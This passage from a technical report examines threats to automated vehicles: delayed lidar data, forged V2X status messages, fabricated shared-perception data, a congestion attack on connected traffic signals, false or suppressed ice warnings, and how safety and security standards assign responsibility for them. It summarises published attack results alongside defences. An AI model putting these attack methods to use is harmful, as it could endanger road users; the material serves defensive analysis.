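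Fusion can also fail when every reading is genuine but one arrives late. Zhang, Luo and colleagues delayed the lidar data by one second in recordings of real driving and ran them through a widely used fusion network. The network misplaced some objects and missed others, including a vehicle only 10 metres ahead. At 50 km/h, a one-second delay means that the network combines camera and lidar data recorded almost 14 metres apart. Earlier studies had produced delays of more than eight seconds by giving perception software unusually complicated inputs. This network is known to be sensitive to late lidar data, and others may be less affected.

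An error in the vehicle's estimated position can misplace objects that the sensors detected correctly, because the software uses that position to locate them on the map. In another test, a position error of less than a metre made the prediction software forecast that a nearby car would accelerate towards the vehicle. Comparing the camera with the lidar would not reveal this error if the software used the same false position to map both sets of readings.

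Researchers have rarely tested sensor fusion under attack. Zhang, Luo and colleagues catalogued 59 attacks on object detection or positioning, of which only four had been tested on systems that combined sensors. Results for the other 55 may overstate the danger to a vehicle with several sensors, because another sensor could have corrected the error, but they provide no evidence that it would have.

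## False messages, maps and weather warnings

An ADS may also act on information that its own sensors cannot confirm in time, such as a report of ice beyond the next bend. This information might come from another vehicle, a roadside unit (a radio fixed beside the road), or a company that supplies maps or forecasts. If it is false, the vehicle can make a dangerous decision even when all its sensors work correctly.

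### What a vehicle may take from outside

Connected vehicles continually broadcast their position and speed, up to ten times a second in North America. The North American format is the Basic Safety Message, which *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions* (Gaber, Wahid and colleagues, 2026) describes as equivalent to Europe's Cooperative Awareness Message.

| Data | Typical content | Decision that may rest on it |
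|---|---|---|
| Vehicle status message | The sender's position, speed and heading | How closely to follow, and whether to enter a blind junction |
| Hazard warning | A crash, ice or emergency braking ahead | Whether to slow down or change lane early |
| Signal-phase message | The state of a traffic light and the time until it changes | How fast to approach, and whether to stop |
| Shared perception | Objects that another vehicle has detected | Whether to brake for a pedestrian hidden behind a van |
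| Digital map | Lanes, speed limits and stop lines | Where to drive, how fast, and where to stop |
| Traffic feed | Jams and closed roads | Which route to take |
| Weather feed | Ice, fog, wind or heavy rain | How fast to drive, and whether to drive at all |

An ADS does not necessarily use all of these, and the danger depends on how it uses them. A false report of a traffic jam delays the vehicle by a few minutes if it only changes the route, but a vehicle that brakes hard based on a false report of emergency braking alone can cause a rear-end collision.

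A vehicle's software may also lose track of whether data came from its own sensors or from outside messages. *Repport on Cyber-Threat Analysis in Autonomous Vehicular Ecosystems* (Cassou-Mounat, Deniau et al.) describes the local dynamic map, a data store inside the vehicle that combines sensor readings with messages from other vehicles. Unless the software records where each entry came from, the planner cannot give a stopped car reported by radio less weight than one detected by lidar.

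### How a vehicle signs a message

V2X systems protect messages with digital signatures. The sender has a private key, which it keeps secret, and a matching public key. A certificate is a file in which a trusted authority confirms that a public key belongs to an approved device. Brecht, Therriault and colleagues (2018), in *A Security Credential Management System for V2X Communications*, describe the American system, which works roughly as follows:

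1. An authority checks that a new radio unit is eligible and gives it an enrolment certificate. The unit uses this like a passport when it requests other certificates.
2. The unit receives pseudonym certificates, which contain no real-world identity. Brecht and colleagues recommend at least 20 for each week, with enough in store for one to three years.
3. To send a message, the unit computes a signature from the message and one of its private keys.
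4. The receiving vehicle uses the public key in the certificate to check that the signature matches the message. It also checks that a trusted authority issued the certificate, that the certificate is still valid, and that the authority has not revoked it.
5. If all the checks succeed, the software considers the message's content.

Vehicles use many certificates to protect privacy. A vehicle might change certificates every five minutes, so that someone listening in two distant places cannot easily tell that the same car passed both. At full size, the American system would issue about 300 billion certificates a year for 300 million vehicles. Europe also uses short-lived pseudonym certificates, along with a central list of trusted authorities, according to ISO/TC 204, the international standards committee for intelligent transport.

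Signatures stop some attacks completely. If someone changes a reported speed from 50 to 80 km/h in transit, the signature no longer matches the message. Someone with a radio but no certificate cannot produce a valid signature. *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (2026) explains that receivers can also reject old recordings by checking the time of the message.

A valid signature shows that an enrolled device sent exactly this message, but not that the content is true. An owner might tamper with the device, or malware might take it over. Even an uncompromised car will calculate a false position, sign it correctly and broadcast it if someone spoofs its satellite signal.

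An attacker who obtained an authority's key could do more. *Pseudonym Scheme Based on Hybrid Certificates for Security Credential Management System* (2026) notes that whoever controlled the root authority, from which all the others derive their trust, would effectively control the whole system. The root certificate lasts 70 years, compared with a week for pseudonym certificates.

The designers of the American system judged false messages by their effect on a human driver. An unpublished risk assessment, which Brecht and colleagues summarise, covered only applications that display warnings. Its conclusions were that the main risk was drivers switching the system off after too many false alarms, and that hacking the certificate system posed no direct risk to life. Neither conclusion holds for a vehicle that brakes automatically and has no driver to overrule it.

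ISO 26262 is written for a single vehicle and does not cover messages between vehicles, according to the *Safety Treatment in Connected and Automated Driving Functions Report* (2021) from 5GAA, an association of vehicle and telecoms companies. UN Regulation 155, on vehicle cybersecurity, does list false V2X messages as a threat.

### False speeds and the traffic lights they control

In one encounter that Gaber and colleagues simulated, a stationary vehicle reported that it was travelling at 46 m/s (166 km/h). The vehicle behind relied on that report to choose its own speed. It accelerated from almost zero and hit the stationary vehicle two seconds later at 24 km/h.

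False reports of speed and similar data raised the number of collisions in an hour of simulated traffic from 66 to 105. Only 17 of the 105 involved a vehicle that was acting on a false message at the time, so some of the increase came from indirect effects or chance. Several other types of attack left the total unchanged or slightly lower.

Gaber and colleagues simulated harsh conditions. One vehicle in five was an attacker, and vehicles acting on messages had the simulator's usual check for a safe following speed switched off. They ran one traffic scenario with one set of random numbers. They also disabled message security, though this matters less, because an attacker with valid certificates could have signed the same messages. The results apply to a vehicle that relies only on messages, and one with a working radar would probably have stayed where it was.

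A false status message can also disrupt vehicles that never receive it. In *Exposing Congestion Attack on Emerging Connected Vehicle based Traffic Signal Control*, Chen, Yin and colleagues (2018) studied an American system that uses status messages to set how long each traffic light stays green. The system had cut total delay by 26.6% in tests at real junctions in Arizona and California. The researchers assumed a single attacker in a parked car with valid certificates, who could lie only about position and speed.

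The roadside computer has only a few seconds to make each plan, so by default it plans just two stages of the signal cycle ahead. It narrows the options to those that leave the fewest vehicles unserved, then picks the one with the least delay. One false vehicle that seems due to arrive late can therefore make it extend the green lights until that vehicle could pass, while real traffic waits on the other roads. This raised the total delay by up to 68.1%. The system had reduced the delay to 0.734 of its original level, so a 68.1% increase made it 23.4% worse than with no such system (0.734 × 1.681 = 1.234).

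A faster computer that plans five stages ahead would only partly solve the problem. In a simulation of a real junction, the attack on this version added only 4.8% to the delay when every vehicle carried a radio. But equipping every vehicle will take decades, and until then the system has to estimate where the vehicles without radios are. A false report of a car stopped far back from the junction made it infer a queue in front of that car. With half the vehicles equipped, the total delay rose by 193.3%. While traffic was jammed, 22% of vehicles needed more than seven minutes for a trip that normally takes half a minute.

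The attack changed only the length and order of the green lights and did not give conflicting directions a green light at the same time. An ADS at this junction would correctly wait at a red light, and an ambulance might be stuck behind it. All the attack results come from simulation, though Chen and colleagues filmed the junction for an hour and used the real traffic counts.

Two later papers continued this work. *Impact Evaluation of Falsified Data Attacks* (Huang, Wong and colleagues, 2020) studies an attacker who does not know the control software and must build an approximate model of it. *Detecting Data Spoofing in Connected Vehicle based Intelligent Traffic Signal Control* (Shen, Wan and colleagues) explores how roadside sensors could reveal that a reported vehicle does not exist.

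### Objects that only another vehicle can detect

Shared perception lets a vehicle use what others detect. If a van hides a pedestrian from one car, an oncoming car may still detect the pedestrian clearly. The cars can share raw lidar points, the intermediate results of a neural network, or a finished list of objects.

*On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2023) tested all three methods in simulated traffic. Each scenario had three to five connected vehicles, one of which sent false data. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded.

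| What the vehicles share | Adding a false vehicle | Hiding a real vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Raw lidar points | 86.0% | 87.3% |
| Intermediate neural-network results | 90.0% | 99.3% |
| Lists of objects | 98.7% | 0.3% |

Hiding a vehicle from shared lists almost never worked because one honest report kept it listed. Since one report was enough, anyone could also add a false vehicle. A false vehicle counted as a success if it overlapped the intended place at all, which is a generous test.

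Zhang, Jin and colleagues also recorded data from three cars at a test site in Michigan, then added the false data when they replayed the recordings. In one scenario, a fake car crossing the junction made the Apollo driving system stop in the middle of a right turn. In another, the attack hid a car approaching from behind while Apollo was pulling out of a parking space. Apollo detected the car too late and reported a collision.

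In one proposed defence, each vehicle also shares a map of the places it knows to be free or occupied. An invented car then conflicts with an honest vehicle's report of empty road. The paper's abstract gives a detection rate of 91.5%, but the paper lists rates of 81% to 84% for its own individual attacks. The defence also needs at least one honest vehicle with a view of the place where the false car is reported. In the simulations, honest vehicles' maps covered 95.6% of the area within 30 metres of the vehicle under attack, but a quiet road at night might have no other connected vehicles.

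Smaller falsifications are harder to detect. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (Zhang, Zhang and Mao, 2026) moved the apparent positions of real cars by up to half a metre. The free-space defence raises an alarm only when the area of disagreement exceeds about 2.7 square metres. An invented car covers much more than that, but moving a real 4-metre-long car half a metre sideways creates a strip of disagreement of only 2 square metres on each side.

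If the shifts place a neighbouring car slightly closer to the lane in each new frame, tracking software follows the drift and prediction software forecasts that the car will cut in. In a driving simulator, this caused unnecessary braking in 75% of scenarios. When a car really was approaching the lane, shifting its apparent position away from the lane raised the risk of a collision in 40% of scenarios. Existing defences detected fewer than 13% of the attacks.

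Zhang, Zhang and Mao propose a new defence that concentrates on the objects most relevant to the vehicle's next move. It detected 58–84% of the attacks with a false-alarm rate of 5%. If that rate applied to every frame at ten frames a second, there would be a false alarm every two seconds, too often for a vehicle to brake or ignore its neighbours each time. The attacker in these tests knew the neural network that processed the shared data. Zhang, Zhang and Mao consider this realistic because cooperating vehicles usually run the same network, and an attacker can study the copy in their own car.

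### Finding a false sender and shutting it out

Misbehaviour detection is the search for senders of false data. 5GAA's *White Paper on Misbehaviour Detection* (2022) defines misbehaviour as sending incorrect data, whether on purpose or by accident. The broad definition makes sense because a receiver usually cannot tell whether incorrect data comes from an attacker or from a car with faulty satellite positioning.

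*Survey on Misbehavior Detection in Cooperative Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2016) separates plausibility checks from consistency checks. A plausibility check compares one sender's data with a model of what is possible. For example, a car at 50 km/h moves about 1.4 metres in a tenth of a second. If its next message puts it 200 metres away, at least one of the two messages is wrong. A consistency check compares messages from several senders, such as one car's reported speed with the average speed of the traffic around it.

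Plausibility checks work even if every other sender is lying, but a careful attacker can keep false messages within plausible limits. Consistency checks can expose a plausible lie, but they often need an honest majority nearby, and pseudonym certificates make a false majority easier to create. A vehicle with 20 valid certificates can pose as 20 vehicles. *SECMACE* (2017) describes how such an attacker could report the same invented hazard under many identities. One remedy is to give each vehicle certificates that are valid only one at a time. Brecht and colleagues rejected five-minute certificates of this kind because each car would need to store more than 300,000 to cover three years and would never use most of them.

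Honest mistakes also complicate the checks. *IPEK* (2026) assumes that vehicles misjudge events more often at greater distances, so even honest ones sometimes send false reports. A single failed check is therefore weak evidence that the sender is malicious. *A Survey of Security and Privacy Issues in V2X Communication Systems* (2022) concludes that a receiver has to watch a sender over time to be reasonably confident. But a vehicle travelling at 80 km/h has only about 4.5 seconds to decide whether to trust a warning of ice 100 metres ahead.

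A vehicle that suspects misbehaviour can report it to a central authority, which compares reports and may revoke the sender's certificates. ETSI's *Intelligent Transport Systems (ITS); Security; Misbehaviour Reporting service; Release 2* (2026) defines a format for these reports in Europe, and SAE International's *V2X Misbehavior Reporting* (2024) defines one for America. 5GAA (2024) also lists milder responses, including partial revocation and a pause in issuing new certificates. A pause alone would do little against a vehicle that already has certificates for the next three years.

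Revocation helps only after the authority has collected reports, reached a decision and sent an updated list to the other vehicles. *Towards a Zero Trust Decentralized Identity Management System for Secure Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes timely distribution as difficult in dense traffic because the lists need frequent updates and a lot of bandwidth. A car parked underground for a week will start with an old list.

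Receivers also have limited space for revocation lists. Brecht and colleagues found a way to identify all of a device's future certificates without listing each one, and they require every receiver to have room for at least 10,000 entries. With 300 million vehicles, that is one entry for every 30,000 vehicles. This should be enough for scattered offenders, but malware that spread through a popular vehicle model could require more entries than a receiver can hold. Receivers with little storage would then keep only the entries marked as most serious.

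### Maps and traffic feeds

A map supplier can sign its files just as a vehicle signs its messages, but in both cases the signature confirms only the source of the data. If an intruder or a careless employee enters the wrong speed limit at the supplier, the file still carries a valid signature. The error then lasts until the next update and affects every vehicle that downloads the file.

Using the lower of the map and sign speed limits protects a vehicle only against a limit that is too high. If someone changes the map's limit for a motorway to 20 km/h, the same rule will make the vehicle drive dangerously slowly. The planner needs some way to recognise an implausibly low limit, such as comparing it with the speed of surrounding traffic.

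False traffic data can be dangerous even though it usually affects only the route. An attacker who wants a vehicle to pass a particular place, perhaps one with an altered sign, could report a nonexistent jam on the main road. A false report that a closed road is open could send vehicles into roadworks or floodwater that their developers never intended them to handle.

### A false ice warning and a missing one

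Weather information affects both how fast an ADS may drive and whether it is still inside its ODD. The distance a vehicle needs to brake to a stop is approximately

*d* = *v*² / (2*μg*),

where *v* is the speed, *g* is 9.81 m/s², and *μ* is the coefficient of friction between tyres and road. A dry road might have a coefficient of about 0.7 and an icy or snowy one 0.2 or less. From 80 km/h, or 22.2 m/s, braking takes about 36 metres at 0.7 and about 126 metres at 0.2. The time the vehicle takes to react adds to both figures.

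Suppose someone sends a false ice warning for a dry road. To keep its braking distance at 36 metres with an assumed friction coefficient of 0.2, a vehicle has to slow from 80 to about 43 km/h. Human drivers can tell that the road is dry and may approach from behind at 80 km/h. If the ODD excludes ice, the vehicle has to end its trip and reach a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state designed to reduce the risk of a crash. It could reasonably stop on a hard shoulder or a side street, but hundreds of vehicles may receive the warning at once and all need somewhere to stop.

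If the ice is real but someone has suppressed the warning, the vehicle continues at 80 km/h, outside its ODD, and its software still uses the dry-road stopping distance of 36 metres. When it detects a stationary car 60 metres ahead, it brakes immediately. On a dry road it would stop 24 metres short of the car, but on the ice it hits the car at about 58 km/h.

A vehicle can check a false warning against other evidence. For example, ice is very unlikely if the outside thermometer reads 15°C. The vehicle can't check a warning that has been suppressed, because it would also receive no message in good weather. If the supplier regularly sent a signed confirmation that no warning was in force, the vehicle could notice when a message was missing.

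Suppressing an ice warning does harm only when the road is icy, but a false warning can work on any day cold enough for ice to be believable. A false warning is probably the easier way for most attackers to cause disruption, though suppression is more likely to kill someone.

### From the forecaster to the vehicle

A warning passes through several organisations before a vehicle acts on it. Cassou-Mounat and colleagues describe a central station that gathers traffic data and distributes it, partly through roadside units. Traffic managers supply information on the state of the road, and police and emergency services can add alerts. The table shows the path of an ice warning through a typical chain.

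| Stage | What happens there | How the warning could become false or disappear | Would a signature added by the traffic centre expose it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Weather stations and road sensors record temperature and moisture | Someone tampers with a sensor | No |
| Forecast | A weather service predicts ice and issues a warning | An intruder adds or deletes a warning | No |
| Traffic centre | Staff or software link the warning to a stretch of road | Someone changes the place, time or severity | No |
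| Delivery | A roadside unit, mobile network or data company passes it on | Someone alters, delays or blocks it | It exposes an alteration but not a block |
| Fleet operator | The operator turns the warning into an instruction, such as to suspend service | Someone changes the rule or sends a false instruction | No |
| Vehicle | The planner lowers the speed or ends the trip | Malware alters the stored warning | No |

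The signature covers only part of one of the six stages. Accidents can produce the same errors at every stage. A sensor may fail, an employee may choose the wrong road, or a network may lose the message. The fault model needs separate entries for a false warning and a missing one, whatever the cause.

### Real cases of forged alerts and false traffic

Nobody seems to have publicly documented an attack on automated vehicles with a false weather warning. In the closest case involving cars, a 2007 demonstration, the security researchers Andrea Barisani and Daniele Bianco sent forged bulletins to a car's navigation unit over the data channel of FM radio. The bulletins could report jams, closed roads and bad weather, and the unit could not check who had sent them. The unit only displayed information and changed the suggested route.

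Attackers have forged public alerts meant for people. In April 2017 someone set off all 156 emergency sirens in Dallas, which the city uses mainly to warn of tornadoes. They sounded on and off for about an hour and a half around midnight, in calm weather. In February 2013 intruders broke into the alert equipment of several American television stations and broadcast a warning that the dead were rising from their graves. Hackers had put a similar message on road signs in Austin four years earlier.

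In January 2018, an employee of Hawaii's emergency agency mistakenly sent a warning of an incoming missile to phones across the islands, and the agency took 38 minutes to send a correction to the same phones. The alert came from the right organisation through the right channel, so no signature check would have stopped it.

People have also manipulated traffic data without breaking into any system. In 2014 two students in Israel used simulated phones to create a false jam in Waze, a navigation app that collects its users' positions. In 2020 the German artist Simon Weckert pulled a handcart with 99 phones along a street in Berlin, and Google Maps showed heavy traffic there. Weckert's phones were real and reported their true positions and speeds. The error arose because the service treated each slow phone as if it were in a car.

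These cases show that a forged or mistaken warning is plausible enough to include in a fault model, but they give no basis for estimating how often one will reach an automated fleet.

### One feed for a whole fleet

An altered sign misleads vehicles one at a time as they pass it, but a false weather warning can reach every vehicle in a city within seconds. The feed is therefore a source of common-cause faults for the fleet. Checking the warning against other vehicles' data does not help if they subscribe to the same feed, because they will all have received it too.

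Buying several feeds may help less than it seems. If a vehicle follows the majority of three weather suppliers and two of them resell the same national forecast, one false entry in that forecast is enough to create a false majority. The manufacturer therefore has to find out where each supplier gets its data, and check again when suppliers change their contracts.

The vehicles' own reactions can then look like new evidence that the false message is true. In Gaber and colleagues' simulation, a stationary attacker falsely reported that it was accelerating, and the vehicle that received the message began to move. That vehicle then broadcast its real speed, and a third vehicle, relying on this truthful message, also pulled away. A false ice warning could spread in a similar way. Vehicles that act on it would slow down and report their low speeds, a traffic service would infer a problem on the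 road, and vehicles that never received the warning would slow down too.

A vehicle can measure temperature and tyre grip without relying on a data supplier, but neither measurement can detect ice on a bridge the vehicle has not yet reached.

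## Which safety and security rules cover which attacks

Vehicle engineers use separate documents for component failures, for sensors and software that are not capable enough, and for hacking. Some attacks fall under several of these documents, and others seem to fall under none. Three examples show the limits of what the documents cover: a speed limit sign altered from 50 to 80, a laser that hides a car from the lidar, and a forged V2X message that warns of ice.

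### What each document covers

ISO 26262 covers faults in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems, such as a failed memory chip or a software bug. It assumes the vehicle would be safe if everything worked as intended. UL Solutions' *Safe and secure autonomy* places "misbehaviors without fault", such as a wrong prediction by a neural network that is running normally, outside ISO 26262. None of the three attacks needs a broken part or a bug, so the standard covers them only where such a fault contributes to the result.

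ISO 21448 covers vehicles that behave dangerously although nothing in them has broken. ISO (2022) attributes such behaviour to functional insufficiencies, which are gaps in the specification or components that are not capable enough. A circumstance on the road, called a triggering condition, exposes the insufficiency. In one of the standard's examples, an emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes. In another, a vehicle cannot handle an uncommon sign because the specification omits it. The standard also covers information from maps and V2X messages if it can affect safety, but it excludes "cybersecurity threats".

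Cybersecurity has its own standard, ISO/SAE 21434, which includes methods for rating attack feasibility. UN Regulation 155 makes cybersecurity a condition of approving a vehicle for sale. It defines cyber security as protection from "cyber threats to electrical or electronic components". Its Annex 5 lists threats that manufacturers must consider, including false V2X messages and the manipulation of information that a sensor collects. The annex's example of sensor manipulation is a magnet that disturbs a sensor on the gearbox, which is very different from a laser attack from the roadside.

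ISO has also published two newer documents, a publicly available specification (PAS) and a technical specification (TS), neither of which is a full international standard. ISO/PAS 8800, on artificial intelligence in road vehicles, extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to the functional insufficiencies of AI models, according to UL Solutions' *Safety-Related Systems in Road Vehicles with Artificial Intelligence*. It is therefore relevant when a neural network misreads the altered sign, but seldom when someone forges a message.

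ISO/TS 5083 gives guidance on the safety of a complete ADS at Levels 3 and 4, from design to operation on the road. It covers cybersecurity in outline, according to *Road vehicles safety for automated driving systems design verification and validation*, a preview by the British standards body BSI. The guidance exempts any ADS that was already operating or under development when it was published. The British edition is dated 31 May 2025, according to BSI's *Road vehicles. Safety for automated driving systems. Design, verification and validation* (2025). The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* puts the robotaxi fleets of China and the United States at 8,000 vehicles in 2025, and the exemption probably applies to most of them.

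The last two documents on the list are American. UL 4600 sets out what the safety case for an autonomous vehicle should address. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, issued cybersecurity guidance in 2022. In the table, "probably" and "disputed" mark places where the wording can be read in more than one way.

| Document | Altered sign | Lidar spoofing | Forged V2X message |
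|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Only if a vehicle fault contributes | Only if a vehicle fault contributes | Only if a vehicle fault contributes |
| ISO 21448 | Probably, as a sign that the software misreads | Accidental interference, but deliberate interference is disputed | Honest mistakes, but not forgeries |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | Disputed | Probably | Yes |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | If an AI model misreads the sign | If an AI model misjudges the lidar points | Only if an AI model processes the message |
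| ISO/TS 5083 | In general terms | In general terms | In general terms |
| UL 4600 | Yes, as a malicious physical act | Yes, as misleading sensor data | Requires a security plan but leaves out the details |
| UN Regulation 155 | Disputed | Probably | Yes, Annex 5 lists it |
| NHTSA guidance | Yes, by name | Yes, as sensor spoofing | Yes, as spoofing over an insecure channel |

### How an altered sign can fall between disciplines

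An altered road sign can be left out of every analysis because each team can defend a reading of its own standard that excludes it. A functional safety engineer working from ISO 26262 can pass the sign to the colleague responsible for ISO 21448 because it breaks no component. That colleague may pass it to the security team because someone altered it on purpose. The security team may reject it too, because nobody touched the vehicle or sent it any data, and treat reading signs as a perception problem.

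The argument for treating a misread road sign as a performance limit is based on the wording of ISO 21448. A table in the standard places hazardous events caused by the vehicle's surroundings, including "passive infrastructure", under ISO 21448 and ISO 26262. A road sign is passive infrastructure, so if the software misreads it, the sign's state is the triggering condition, whether a vandal or a storm caused it.

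The same remedy often helps against both accidents and attacks. Training the sign reader on damaged signs, or comparing its output with the map, reduces the danger from both. However, a remedy for accidents may only partly protect against attacks. The random pulse timing of newer lidars, for example, hampers attackers who create false cars but not those who hide real ones.

Motive would also be an awkward way to decide which standard applies, because the same paint would fall outside ISO 21448 just because the person who applied it had hoped for a crash.

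Two other passages could support excluding deliberate alterations. The standard does not apply to deliberate actions that "clearly violate the system's intended use", and its definition of misuse leaves out using the system with intent to cause harm. Both passages seem to be mainly about people who use the vehicle, such as a passenger who deliberately defeats a safety feature, and somebody who paints a sign is not using the vehicle. This reading is arguable, though, because ISO also counts misuse by "other road participants".

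The argument for treating a deliberately altered sign as a security matter is based on how engineers decide that a risk is small enough. One example acceptance criterion in ISO 21448 is at most one accident per a set number of kilometres, with the number taken from traffic statistics. This works for faded signs but not for attacks, because an attacker chooses the sign and the street. Security engineers instead rate how feasible an attack is.

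They also watch for new attack methods. ISO 21448 requires attention to a vehicle's performance after sale and mentions monitoring incidents in the field. But an attack may appear in a research paper before it causes any incident, so a team that waits for incidents may learn of it only from a crash.

The case for applying security rules is strongest for stickers computed to fool a particular neural network. The network's tendency to misread them is an internal fault of the kind Avižienis and colleagues call a vulnerability, and the table in ISO 21448 assigns attacks on "vehicle security vulnerabilities" to ISO/SAE 21434. The case is weaker for a bag over a stop sign, which requires no knowledge of the vehicle and would also mislead human drivers. The definition in UN Regulation 155 requires a cyber threat to an electronic component, and the bag hardly fits that description.

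The scope and definitions of ISO 21448 do not mention deliberately altered signs, so they do not settle the dispute. On the wording alone, crude alterations fit ISO 21448 better, while computed patterns could reasonably fall under both standards. A manufacturer can apply both. Its perception engineers can find out which alterations the software misreads, and its security engineers can judge who might make them and what they would need. Somebody still needs to have overall responsibility for the entry, or each team may assume that the other has dealt with it.

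### UL 4600 and the American guidance

UL 4600 comes closer to settling the question because it includes malicious physical acts in the safety case. Its third edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), applies to vehicles that drive without human supervision. It does not cover information security in detail, requiring only a security plan and consideration of those prompts (topics that developers must address) that are specific to autonomous vehicles. It does cover reasonably foreseeable misuse, abuse and physical attacks, and gives damage to a sensor as an example of a physical attack.

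A longer scope statement from UL (2023) includes "accidental and malicious physical acts" by occupants, pedestrians, other road users and people who are not on the road. That wording covers somebody who repaints a sign to cause a crash. The statement also includes misleading data from sensors, which covers the output of a spoofed lidar.

The forged message falls under both security and safety rules. How a vehicle checks a digital signature is a security detail, which UL 4600 leaves to other standards. But UL 4600 treats infrastructure and services as part of the assessed product if the vehicle's safety depends on them. A vehicle that slows down when it receives an ice warning depends on the warning service for its safety, so the developers should still explain in the safety case what happens when a warning is false.

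UL 4600 does not require a vehicle to keep driving through every attack on the list. Developers may exclude a condition from the ODD, but they must argue that the exclusion does not itself create an unacceptable risk. The scope statement gives snow as an example. A vehicle whose ODD excludes snow may still meet an unforecast shower, so the developers argue that it can stop in its lane despite the snow, and show that snow is rare enough in the city where the vehicle operates for occasional stops to be acceptable.

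The argument from rarity would not work for altered signs, because anyone who wanted to stop the fleet could alter more of them.

Conformity with UL 4600 also does not show the public how well a vehicle copes with a repainted sign. According to UL's *Intent and key principles*, the standard sets no performance criteria and no pass/fail criteria for safety. *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, which a principal contributor to the standard updated in 2021, explains that an independent assessor must audit the safety case, mainly for completeness and traceability. The assessor may work for the manufacturer, and the manufacturer need not publish the safety case. Readers can consult the voting draft that UL (2019) released for personal use, which is nearly identical to the first edition but predates the current one by more than three years.

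Of the documents in the table, NHTSA's *Cybersecurity Best Practices for the Safety of Modern Vehicles* (2022) is the most explicit about altered signs. It lists road sign modification and sensor spoofing as risks for manufacturers to consider. It also advises limiting "replay, integrity compromise, and spoofing" of information sent over shared and possibly insecure channels, a recommendation that covers the forged ice warning.

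NHTSA includes sign modification in a cybersecurity document, which gives a manufacturer's security team a reason to take responsibility for it. UL's document gives the safety team a reason to do so too. The two documents are compatible, and if a manufacturer followed both, each team would examine sign modification.

But the guidance is voluntary and, as NHTSA stresses, does not have the force of law. American manufacturers are still legally required to notify NHTSA of safety defects in their vehicles. The agency declined to define some terms in the guidance partly because a definition might seem to limit that requirement. If a few stickers on a sign reliably made a vehicle speed, NHTSA could argue that the sign reader was defective, regardless of who put them there. A manufacturer could answer that the vandal was at fault, and the outcome would probably depend on how easily the sign reader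 failed and what the manufacturer knew.

### The UN rules for automated driving

In June 2026, the vehicle regulations forum of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) adopted identical rules for automated driving systems (ADS) under two international agreements. The proposal in UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) became a UN regulation under the 1958 agreement, whose members accept one another's vehicle approvals. The proposal in UNECE's *ADS* (2026) became a global technical regulation under the 1998 agreement, which has no mutual recognition. The United States, Canada and China belong only to the 1998 agreement. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle rules, lists the UN regulation as number 185 and the global technical regulation as number 26.

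Under these rules, a manufacturer must run an audited safety management system, test the ADS in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and monitor its performance after sale. It must also write a safety case showing that the ADS poses no unreasonable risk. An approval authority has grounds to ask about repainted signs under this general duty, because they can create an unreasonable risk as easily as faded ones.

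The rules also require an ADS to drive at least as well as a competent human driver, according to *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026), a report by the Emirates' news agency, WAM. How this standard applies depends on the alteration. Most drivers would recognise a stop sign with a few stickers on it, so a vehicle that failed to stop would not meet the standard. A well-made fake 80 speed-limit sign on an open road might deceive any driver, so a vehicle that obeyed it would arguably have met the standard. Lidar spoofing has no human equivalent, but an authority could compare the vehicle's result with a human driver's. A vehicle that hit a pedestrian because a laser had hidden her from its lidar would have done worse than a driver who could see her.

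UNECE's working party is preparing guidance to help manufacturers and authorities interpret the rules. UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) was still a draft, with a revised version due for the working party's meeting in mid-September 2026. One proposed passage, in UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, describes the cybersecurity problems manufacturers should report as threats to a "safety relevant ECU" (electronic control unit, one of the vehicle's computers). The passage no longer includes an earlier item about manipulation of the ADS's control channel.

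If authorities adopted that wording, a manufacturer could reasonably leave altered signs out of its cybersecurity reports. Counts of attacks based on those reports would then be too low. The authorities might still learn of a crash at such a sign as a safety incident, but they might not learn of near misses.

### Which texts are binding

ISO and UL standards are voluntary unless a law, a regulator or a contract requires them. Even when they are voluntary, manufacturers commonly use ISO/SAE 21434 to show that they meet UN Regulation 155, and a court may ask why a company ignored a standard that its competitors followed.

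| Text | Position in late 2026 | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262, ISO 21448, ISO/SAE 21434, ISO/PAS 8800, ISO/TS 5083, UL 4600 | Published | Voluntary |
| NHTSA's 2022 guidance | Published | Voluntary |
| UN Regulation 155 | In force | Binds manufacturers wherever national or EU law requires it for approval |
| UN Regulation 185 on ADS | Adopted in June 2026, expected to take effect in January 2027 | Will bind manufacturers that seek approval under it |
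| Global Technical Regulation 26 on ADS | Adopted in June 2026 | Binds manufacturers only after a country puts it into national law |
| EU regulation on fully automated vehicles | Adopted in August 2022 | Binding throughout the EU |
| Automated Vehicles Act 2024, Great Britain | Enacted, with full implementation planned for 2027 | Binding as its provisions take effect |

Press reports differ on when the UN's ADS rules take effect. WAM reported in June that they would take effect in about a month, while the secretary of the UNECE working party gave the date as January 2027 in The Korea Herald. January is more plausible for Regulation 185, because the 1958 agreement gives its members six months to object to a new regulation.

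The EU has applied UN Regulation 155 to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024, so it is the main binding text there on forged V2X messages. The EU also has its own regulation for driverless vehicles, the European Commission's *laying down rules for the application of Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2022), which sets procedures and technical specifications for approving the ADS. EU law can adopt a UN regulation either as a requirement or as an alternative to the EU's own rules (European Commission, 2025), so a manufacturer might be able to choose between Regulation 185 and the EU text.

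In Great Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to set safety principles under which automated vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. In 2025 the government said it planned to implement the act fully in the second half of 2027. As with the UN's similar standard, whether the principles cover an attack will depend largely on whether a careful and competent driver would have noticed the alteration.

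In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards and do not need advance approval. By voting for the global technical regulation, the country committed to considering the rules through its own procedures, but not to adopting them. NHTSA (2026) asked for public comments on the draft in January, partly to decide how the draft might relate to future American rules. Members of Congress have also proposed bills that would require manufacturers to prepare safety cases.

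## Writing deliberate attacks into a hazard analysis

Whichever of these rules apply, the manufacturer has to write the fault model itself. A team can build one in seven steps:

1. List every input that a driving decision relies on.
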